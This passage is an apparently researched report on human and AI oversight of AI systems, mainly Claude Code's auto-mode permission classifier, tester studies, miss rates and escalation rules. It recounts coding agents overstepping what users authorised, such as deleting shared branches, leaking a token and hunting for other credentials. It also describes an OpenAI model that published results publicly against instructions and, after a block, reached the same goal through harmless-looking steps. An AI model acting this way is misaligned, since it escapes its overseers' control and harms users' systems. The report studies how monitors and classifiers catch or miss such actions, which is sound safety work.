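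Some experiments have had more success in reducing over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations can reduce it, and Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can too. Cognitive forcing means making people think before they accept a machine's answer, for example by having them decide first. The safety net in PRAIM also came after the person's own decision. A ward could likewise ask nurses to record their concern before showing them the prediction, though the Ohio State experiment did not test this.

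There is less evidence about training. According to the university's account, good AI performance and brief training will not guarantee safety, but the account does not describe any comparison between trained and untrained participants. Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes, but their experiment included only 12 licensed nurses and so provides little evidence about experienced staff. The 2024 meta-analysis offers broader support, since synergy was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. Training people in when to doubt an AI might still work, however, because it is different from expertise in the task.

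Such a course would have to teach nurses to recognise particular errors, because general scepticism can also lead them to reject correct warnings. In the ward example, the nurse follows AI B on 10 of the 12 emergencies it misses. If training cut that to 5 and the nurse still acted on every correct warning, the pair would miss 5 emergencies, one fewer than the nurse alone. But if the nurse also started ignoring half of the warnings about the 6 emergencies that only AI B notices, the pair would miss 8. A hospital could tell these outcomes apart by giving nurses a mix of correct and badly wrong predictions before and after the course, and counting the errors they catch and the correct warnings they reject.

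## Approving the commands of a coding agent

In the Ohio State experiment, an AI advised and people judged. Coding agents reverse these roles, with the AI doing the work and a person deciding only whether each step may go ahead. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a developer describes a task in ordinary language, and an AI model edits files and runs commands on the developer's computer until it has finished. Claude Code originally asked the developer's permission before most commands. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI gives or refuses permission, and in August it made this the default for many customers.

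The main hazard is that an agent goes further than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. All three were trying to finish their tasks. An approver, human or AI, therefore has to judge both whether a command is dangerous and whether the user has authorised it.

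### Why Anthropic moved the decision

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that asking users for permission had become a weak check. Users approved 97% of requests, and a developer might face dozens or hundreds a day. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the requests.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence that people approve commands without reading them, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. Testing whether people read the requests requires planting dangerous commands and counting the refusals, as Anthropic later did. The sessions without any approval requests are better evidence of a problem, although some may have run in isolated environments where an agent can do little damage.

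Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on those plans the next week. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists some exceptions that still start in manual mode, including sessions launched by scripts and a configuration for American health-privacy law.

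Manual mode is management by consent on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Auto mode also requires consent but lets another machine give it. The user can still switch modes during a session.

### How a command gets permission

Auto mode sorts each action that the agent proposes:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once. So do actions that match a narrow permission rule the user has written.
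2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can inspect and undo them with version control, which keeps a history of changes.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block the action. On its first pass it answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
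4. If the first pass flags the action, the classifier considers it again and reasons step by step before deciding.

When a command is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode escalates to the user, who then approves commands by hand. If a script started the session, there is no user to ask, so the program stops instead.

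Few blocks should therefore reach a person. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Cursor, which makes a competing tool with a similar classifier, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that only about 7% of chats are interrupted.

### What the second pass costs

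Anthropic tested the classifier in March on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 invented attempts to send private data outside the company.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions allowed | Invented data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

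The two passes run in sequence, and an action is blocked only if both object, so adding the second pass can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 dangerous ones. The first pass alone would block 850 of the harmless actions, and both passes together would block 40. The second pass would therefore prevent 810 unnecessary blocks but let through about one more dangerous action.

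A needless block only forces the agent to take a detour, but after twenty blocks the user has to approve commands by hand again. With an 8.5% false-alarm rate, an agent would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. The lower rate delays the return to manual approval, and the higher miss rate is part of the tradeoff.

The 17% is a rough estimate. It corresponds to 9 of the 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% would be 3.4 actions, so it is presumably an average over several runs. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, just as a test on stored mammograms leaves out cancers that nobody has found yet.

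### Danger and consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to shared code. The agent prepares a command that would overwrite the code's recorded history, and the classifier treats the request as permission. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every remedy it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

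Preventing these misses requires knowing what the user meant, which only the user knows, so better recognition of dangerous commands would not prevent them.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to repeat the agent's mistake. It also removes the results of earlier commands, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. In tests on the overreaching actions, the classifier did worse when it received this material. A version that received only the actions had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

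Because of this filtering, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Withholding the explanations should nevertheless make the classifier's errors more independent of the agent's. They are unlikely to be completely independent, because in March the classifier was itself a Claude model and may have been prone to some of the same mistakes.

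### Testing people against the classifier

For its comparison with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers answered permission requests while working on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

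The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 143 − 6 = 137 commands, and neither stopped 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
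|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could have stopped a command, as in a parallel check, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is six more than the classifier alone would have stopped, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. To add those six, 1,053 people had to answer every request in their sessions, which is a poor use of a review budget.

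People also helped least with the commands that the classifier missed, refusing only 5% of them compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, people would have refused about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a shortfall. The correlation in the joint-miss formula is only about 0.09, but it removed more than half of the small benefit that people could have provided.

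The main problem is that people refused so few commands of any kind. Even if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, the combined detection rate would have been only 90.5%. To halve the number of joint misses, people would have had to catch half of what the classifier missed, ten times the share they actually caught.

### How attention declined

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, a relative drop of about 70%. The classifier's detection rate stayed flat. Singh and Szajnfarber had to assume how quickly the expert in their minefield simulation tired, whereas Anthropic measured the decline in people's detection rate.

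The overall figure of 13.6% therefore depends on how long the sessions were. A developer who answers hundreds of requests a day may be closer to 5% for most of that day. But the decline may not be entirely due to fatigue. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random. Testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, in which case part of the decline is due to less careful people being overrepresented late in the sessions.

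Testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue does not fully explain the low detection rate. Shorter sessions or more frequent breaks would at best have brought the rate back to 17%.

### What the tester study leaves open

Anthropic designed the study, published it itself and had a commercial interest in the result. The headline comparison gives no false-alarm rates, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March makes it implausible that Anthropic's classifier did so, but that figure comes from a different test of an earlier version. Anthropic does not say how many different dangerous commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the 116 misses might come from one or two blind spots that recurred across many sessions.

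The testers may have been less careful than real developers because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Every session also included one planted dangerous command, which is probably more than developers see in ordinary work, and people tend to overlook things they almost never see. The study gives no way to measure these opposing effects. Only a very large bias could close the gap between 13.6% and 89.0%, but a modest one could change the 0.6 points that people add.

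The choice of commands is a more serious limitation. The vendor planted clearly dangerous commands, so testers mainly had to notice the danger. The classifier's misses in March mostly concerned consent, about which a project's owner knows something the classifier does not. The study therefore tested people on a task where they had no special advantage. It is strong evidence against relying on people to spot destructive commands in a long series of requests, but weaker evidence about whether they would recognise that an agent had misunderstood them.

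The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve commands. Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asks for more independent confirmation. His greater worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Auto mode has a separate check that scans incoming material for this and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

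Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test that protection. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models running in auto mode. But with no permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Because the models resisted nearly every attempt without those checks, the test provides very little evidence about what auto mode adds.

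### Why another test found an 81% miss rate

In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a far worse result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches or cancelling stale computing jobs. The requests varied in how clearly they stated the task, how many items they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. A fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job" while similarly named jobs had to keep running.

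The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected items outside the user's authorisation. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, a false-alarm rate of about 20%.

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from actions the classifier never checked. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits inside the project, which pass without a check. The user had not authorised 51 of these edits, and all 51 count as misses. The classifier allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it did check, or 70.3%. The unchecked edits therefore account for about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two results.

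Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work in which an agent had accidentally overreached. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side and made many of the instructions vague. Their scenarios concentrated on consent, which was already the classifier's main weakness, and the classifier could not read the command results that might have shown who owned what. Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's.

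The classifier was more likely to flag an action when a mistake could do more damage, but it was not much better at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

Ji and colleagues also counted whole tasks, which is closer to the mission level. The agent safely completed 38 of the 128 tasks without permission checks and 42 with auto mode. Although the classifier blocked 27 unauthorised actions, the agent safely completed only four more tasks, and with one run of each task, even that gain could be due to chance. Blocking one wrong action does not lead to a safely completed task if the classifier misses another, or if a false alarm prevents the agent from finishing.

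The test covered one agent model and the version of auto mode available in April. Another AI model judged whether each action was safe, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Because nobody gave the same requests to human approvers, the 81% figure does not show that people would do better, although users would at least know which jobs were theirs.

An overlapping team later measured how often vague instructions cause trouble when nobody checks the commands. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 2,208 versions of 69 maintenance tasks. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8–67.8% of runs. Unclear targets caused most of the wrong choices, and signs that a mistake would be serious barely made the agents less willing to act. An approver would often see unauthorised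 actions in such work, whereas the 10,000 ordinary actions in Anthropic's test contained few if any.

Auto mode also changed between these tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with invented scenarios for two weeks and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks that Apollo had not shared, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Morey and colleagues had warned that a fix can introduce new failures, as this one did on a small scale.

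| Test | What the classifier had to stop | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 invented data leaks | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, March | 52 real overreaching actions | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 91 unauthorised actions that reached the classifier | 70.3% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 142 unauthorised actions, including unchecked edits | 81% |
| Apollo Research, after the changes | Invented attacks | 7% |
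| Tester study | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |

Changes to the classifier explain some of the variation, but the March and April results are only weeks apart and range from 5.7% to 81%. A company deciding whether to use auto mode has to judge which of these tests resembles its own work. A team that gives precise instructions in a well-separated test environment can expect results closer to the low figures than a team that asks for a general tidy-up of shared servers.

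### Single commands and whole sessions

These miss rates apply to single actions, but damage can build up over a session. If an agent persisted with one dangerous aim and each attempt had an independent 17% chance of approval, at least one of the first three attempts would get through 1 − 0.83³ = 43% of the time. The real figure should be lower, because the classifier will often block similar attempts for the same reason and the agent usually looks for a safer way. The calculation still shows why auto mode calls the user after a limited number of blocks.

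Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. An AI model graded how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

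These percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 2.6% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have been about equally common in both. Anthropic does not report what share of sessions was flagged in each mode, and it did not assign users to modes at random. Auto mode was still optional, and Anthropic had advised against using it in place of careful review on high-stakes infrastructure. Some manual sessions may have had more harm because their users were working on systems where more could go wrong. But auto mode suits longer tasks, which give an agent more opportunities to do damage in each session. The comparison supports the tester study because human approval often failed to prevent serious harm in real work, but it cannot establish that auto mode caused the lower figure.

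OpenAI, which makes the competing agent Codex, concluded from its own incidents that checking single actions was not enough. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it also published them in a public code repository. In another case, after an action was blocked, it pursued the same goal through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction.

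Anthropic's classifier also receives the earlier actions in a session, but it uses them to decide whether to allow the next action, while OpenAI's monitor assesses where the sequence is leading. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent decides what to do next, and the user learns of the block only if the agent asks or reaches the limit. OpenAI's monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what has happened and may let the model continue.

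Returning the decision to a person makes sense if false alerts are rare and the person can see the whole sequence. OpenAI said that the first version of its monitor was deliberately conservative and that it was working to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is much weaker evidence than Anthropic's, because OpenAI gave no miss rate or false-alarm rate and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour.

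### Reviewing plans instead of commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users who approve almost every command evidently do not approve everything they are shown.

The difference does not measure how well people detect hazards. Users may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or because they prefer another design, and plans probably give them reason to object more often than commands do. Nobody has reported how many dangerous plans users approved. The 39% is evidence that people engage with plans, which they must do to catch a dangerous one, but they can engage with a plan and still miss the danger.

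There are good reasons to expect users to judge a plan better than a single command. Judging a plan depends on what the user wants, which the user knows best. A usage study by Anthropic found the same division in practice, with people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. Users also see the plan before any damage is done, and they make one decision instead of many small ones. A single command often makes sense only to someone who has followed the steps before it.

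Reviewing plans could also help the classifier. If the user approves a plan that names the three branches to delete, the classifier can compare each command with a clear statement of consent. That should reduce the kind of miss that was most common in March, although Anthropic has not published a test of it. A vague plan could make such misses more likely, because the classifier might mistake approval of "tidy the repository" for permission to delete something.

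Plan review cannot replace checks on actions, because agents often overreach in response to something unexpected. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials, a step no plan would have listed. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. The classifier blocked that upload, and the user had to decide what to do next. A person who had approved a sensible plan beforehand could not have prevented either action without watching the session.

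On this evidence, the most defensible allocation is for the user to review the plan and a few especially serious actions, and for the classifier to review routine commands. Some of the companies that Anthropic interviewed already work this way. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most of his work but verifies each action by hand on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

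That recommendation is in tension with the company's own finding that people refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. It is reasonable only if people pay much closer attention when reviewing a few important actions on a system they know than when answering a long series of requests on someone else's. The 17% detection rate early in a session is not encouraging, but those testers did not know that any particular request mattered. A second study could have testers work on their own projects, and plant a dangerous step in a plan for some and in a request marked as high-stakes for others. It should also count how often each group refuses harmless steps, since people who reject 39% of plans will stop some dangerous ones by chance.

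## Deciding which cases an AI should pass to a person

Claude Code's auto mode calls in the user after a set number of blocked actions. This limits how long the agent can keep trying, but it doesn't identify the cases where a person's judgement would help most. An escalation rule has to compare the likely result if the AI acts alone with the likely result if the person decides, and weigh any improvement against the time the person would spend.

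### The escalation rule

Suppose a wrong decision loses 100 points and a review loses 5. If the AI has a probability *e* of being wrong, letting it act loses 100 × *e* points on average. Escalating loses 5, provided the reviewer is always right. Escalating therefore loses fewer points on average when 100 × *e* is more than 5, that is, when *e* is above 5%.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold gives a lower average cost if the AI's estimates of its own accuracy are correct. The paper expresses the threshold as the confidence the AI needs before acting, which is 95% in this example.

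Real reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer gets the case wrong with probability *h*, an error costs *L* and a review costs *c*, the AI should escalate when

*e* × *L* > *c* + *h* × *L*

or, dividing by *L*, when *e* > *c*/*L* + *h*. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same threshold for a small AI model that can hand its task to a stronger one, so that *h* is the stronger model's error rate.

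| Reviewer's error rate | Average cost of escalating | Escalate if the AI's chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5% |
| 3% | 5 + 3 = 8 | 8% |
| 20%, because of overload | 5 + 20 = 25 | 25% |

A case that the AI has a 10% chance of getting wrong should go to a reviewer who errs 3% of the time. If overload raises that reviewer's error rate to 20%, the AI should decide the same case itself, because its own chance of error is still 10%.

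The value of *h* should be the reviewer's error rate on the cases that the AI would escalate, which are often hard for people too. A reviewer who errs on 3% of all cases might err on 15% of those, and the threshold would then be 20%. Ignoring this difference can give misleading results. In Shaikh's simulation, the two models together answered 96.0% of questions correctly, although the stronger one was right only 90% of the time. Shaikh warns readers to give the 96.0% figure no weight, because the simulated stronger model did as well on hard questions as on easy ones.

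The harm from an error also depends on whether the AI missed a hazard or stopped a safe action. Suppose a missed hazard counts as a loss of 100 points, a needless stop as 10, and a review as 5. A "safe" verdict is then worth reviewing when it is more than 5% likely to be wrong, but a "dangerous" verdict only when it is more than 50% likely to be wrong. An AI can therefore have wide authority to stop actions and very little to clear them, even if it is equally accurate at both.

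### When language models ask for help

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models follow such a rule. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The correct answers came from large sets of recorded human decisions. A fifth set, used as a side check, covered whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, and the models escalated 68–100% of those dilemmas.

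In each trial, the model first read a case and a hint about how predictable such cases were, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, and made a prediction. It then saw its prediction again and chose whether to implement it or pass the case to a person. By varying the accuracy given in the hint, the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model passed cases to a person half the time. That accuracy implies a ratio between the penalty for an error and the penalty for a review, even though nobody had given the models any penalties.

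| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite value |

The last two models escalated more than half of their cases at every accuracy level given in the hint. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a model that behaves as if errors mattered about a fifth as much, and a test of prediction accuracy would not reveal the change. The spread between the thresholds matters more than any single value, because the thresholds are rough estimates from straight lines fitted to noisy behaviour, and several of the models are small or old.

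The researchers then removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). Average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The method is indirect, since it assumes that a model applies the same threshold with and without a hint.

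GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%. But its estimates were as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. A company that checked only the average would miss these errors, and its reviewers would spend their time on loans the model could have handled and never see many of the comments it misjudged.

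Overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold. If the rule calls for 95% confidence and the AI overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points, it will act on cases where it is right only 85% of the time. Each of those cases loses 15 points on average, compared with 5 for a review. Shaikh simulated a more extreme form, in which some of the small model's failures looked exactly like successes. When 30% of the failures did, the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37% and overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

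DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to correct the models' behaviour by telling them that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, which means they should escalate when their accuracy is below 75%. They also had the models reason for longer. The table shows the share of decisions to act or escalate that matched this rule.

| Intervention | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
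| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stating the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Even the best combination left about one choice in eight wrong. Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples was much more effective. The examples took the accuracy from the hint, calculated the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of a review. The trained model chose correctly almost every time, including on films, which had not been part of its training.

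This result depends on the hint. Without it, accuracy fell to about 84%, because the model invented a figure for its own accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. When an error counted four times as much as a review, a figure in that range nearly always led the model to act, and it chose correctly only 48–68% of the time. Training had taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate how likely it was to be wrong, which is harder, and which an AI has to do when it has no hint.

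### Learning when to defer

A rule based only on the AI's confidence ignores the reviewer's error rate. Learning to defer trains the routing rule on the errors of both the AI and the reviewer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who trained the AI's predictions and the routing rule together.

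This hypothetical example uses the same costs as before to show what the second set of errors adds. An AI checks photographs of machine parts for cracks. Some photographs are blurred, and others are sharp but show an unusual part.

| Photograph | AI's error rate | Reviewer's error rate | Cost if the AI decides | Cost of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 20% | 25% | 20 | 30 |
| Sharp, unusual part | 10% | 1% | 10 | 6 |

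A rule that escalates the AI's least certain cases sends the reviewer the blurred photographs first, and each one raises the average loss by 10 points. A rule trained on the errors of both the AI and the reviewer leaves the blurred photographs with the AI and escalates the unusual parts, each of which lowers the average loss by 4 points. Training this rule requires records of the reviewer's decisions on both kinds of photograph, along with the correct answers.

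Such records are expensive. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, point out that standard training needs every expert's answer to every training example, which defeats the purpose of using experts sparingly. Their method asks at most one expert about each example. It works whether engineers train the AI's predictions and the routing rule together, or train the predictions first and keep them fixed while training the routing rule. In their experiments, it matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries. They assume, however, that somebody already knows the correct answers.

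In safety work, the reviewer's verdict is often the only answer on record. If the organisation treats that verdict as the truth, the reviewer's measured error rate is zero, and the escalation rule sends too many cases to the reviewer. Records of reviewers working alone can also mislead. The nurses and students in the Ohio State experiment made different mistakes once they had seen the AI's prediction, so if reviewers will see the AI's opinion, the rule needs data from reviewers who also saw it.

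An organisation can also learn while the system is running, but it then gets feedback only on the cases it escalates. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time when it reports high confidence. The first five such cases sent for review have a 59% chance of all being correct. A system that assumed perfect accuracy from this result would stop escalating those cases, and no one would find the 10% it gets wrong. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the AI's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. Sending a random sample of confident cases to a person serves the same purpose and is easier to explain to the reviewers.

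### Queues and tired reviewers

So far each review has carried a fixed penalty. In practice an organisation has a review budget, a limited amount of human attention in a given period, and every escalated case delays the ones behind it. Saketos and colleagues include this delay in the penalty for escalating. Suppose each case adds 1 point for every hour until its review is finished, the reviewer finishes one case an hour and never errs, and no further cases arrive. Escalating a case to an empty queue adds 5 points for the review and 1 for the wait, so the threshold is 6%. If ten cases are already waiting, the wait adds 11 points instead of 1, and the threshold rises to 16%.

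A rule like this makes sense when delay is undesirable but not dangerous. The crews in the Überlingen collision had only seconds to act, so any backlog would have been unacceptable. A hospital or factory can sometimes safely delay an action until a reviewer is free, but the rule still lets more errors through on busy days, and someone should decide in advance how many are tolerable.

Saketos and colleagues tested their method by having Qwen models answer mathematical and medical questions. They simulated the queue and the experts, who were always right. Taking the queue into account saved nothing when the experts could finish each case before the next arrived, but it became important when they were slower.

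Long queues may also make reviewers less accurate. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this using 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. An AI guard scored each action's risk and escalated those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. Turan set the penalty at 50 for allowing the worst actions and 1 for escalating a harmless one. With penalties this unequal and a reviewer who never erred, escalating almost everything resulted in the lowest penalty.

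Turan then added reviewer fatigue. The reviewer judged perfectly up to a certain number of cases, after which reliability fell by two percentage points with each further case until it reached 20%, where it stayed.

| Cases before fatigue begins | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions allowed at that share | Dangerous actions allowed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
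| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each row, escalating everything was less safe than escalating about two thirds or three quarters of the actions. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The high miss rates also reflect a weak guard and a hard set of actions that one person labelled.

Anthropic's tester study found that people refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but escalating more cases can still improve safety even if reviewers become less attentive. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 cases containing 20 hazards and catches 18. The AI then escalates another 100 cases containing 2 hazards. If the extra work lowers the reviewer's detection rate from 90% to 85%, the reviewer catches 18.7 hazards on average, slightly more than before. If the rate falls to 75%, the reviewer catches only 16.5. The break-even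 rate is about 82%. Finding out whether a real team would stay above that rate requires varying the number of escalated cases and counting the hazards caught, which none of these studies did with people.

### Ranking cases by what a review would change

When reviewers can see only a fifth of the cases, they should see the ones where review is most likely to prevent an error. The MASAI trial assigned its second reader by risk score, but reviewing a risky case is a poor use of time if the reviewer cannot improve the result. Suppose one answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, but a reviewer could correct only 10% of such errors. Another has a 15% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer could correct 80% of such errors. Reviewing the first prevents an error 4% of the time, and reviewing the second does so 12% of the time.

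Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank cases by

review value = risk of error × ease of correction × severity ÷ cost of review

A test of the idea used 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, of which exactly half were wrong. With a budget of 144 reviews, nearly all the answers selected were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk or by review value. About 43 of the errors selected by risk had a clear correction, compared with about 102 of those selected by review value. Ranking by risk therefore left 88.1% of the 360 wrong answers uncorrected, while ranking by review value left 71.6%.

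This test involved no human reviewers. The researchers planted the errors and applied fixed rules under which a wrong number taken from a table was always correctable and a wrong conclusion never was. The ranking also favoured wrong table numbers, so the test's design almost guaranteed it some advantage. When the researchers weighted errors by severity, the ranking left more harm behind, because the most severe errors were among the hardest to correct.

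That last result calls for caution in safety work. A reviewer who cannot work out the right answer can often still stop the action, which may be enough to prevent the harm, but Park and colleagues gave no credit for this. In a safety system, "ease of correction" should therefore mean the chance that the reviewer recognises the danger and can prevent it, whether or not the reviewer can also repair the AI's answer.

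### Reviewing part of a case

An AI can also handle most of a case itself and ask a person about the rest. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided the review of a paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. An AI scored all ten, and they examined which aspects a human reviewer should also judge to predict the average score the paper's reviewers gave it.

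Under one rule, a person scores the aspects that affect the overall score and on which the AI's scores do little to predict the human judgement. A large gap between the AI and the reviewers is not enough. If the AI always scores clarity two points too high, subtracting two points removes the error without asking a reviewer. But if the AI gives every paper nearly the same score for originality while reviewers disagree widely about which papers are original, only a person can supply the missing information. This rule did clearly better than choosing the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement.

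GPT-5-mini was off by an average of 1.87 points when asked directly to score a paper out of ten. A statistical model using GPT-5-mini's scores on ten aspects of the paper was off by about 0.70, and a model using human judgements on all ten was off by 0.481. Using the AI's scores with human judgements on only three aspects gave an error of 0.475. Results for two other AI models were similar. The rule for choosing which aspects people should judge picked evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed division would have worked just as well as deciding case by case.

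An AI extracted the human judgements on three aspects from existing reviews; nobody asked reviewers for them directly. The same reviewers had also given the scores that the method was meant to predict. When the researchers took the judgements from one reviewer and the scores from the others, the method still recovered most of the benefit of a full human review, though somewhat less than before. They make no claim about time saved, since a reviewer has to read the paper however many questions the form has.

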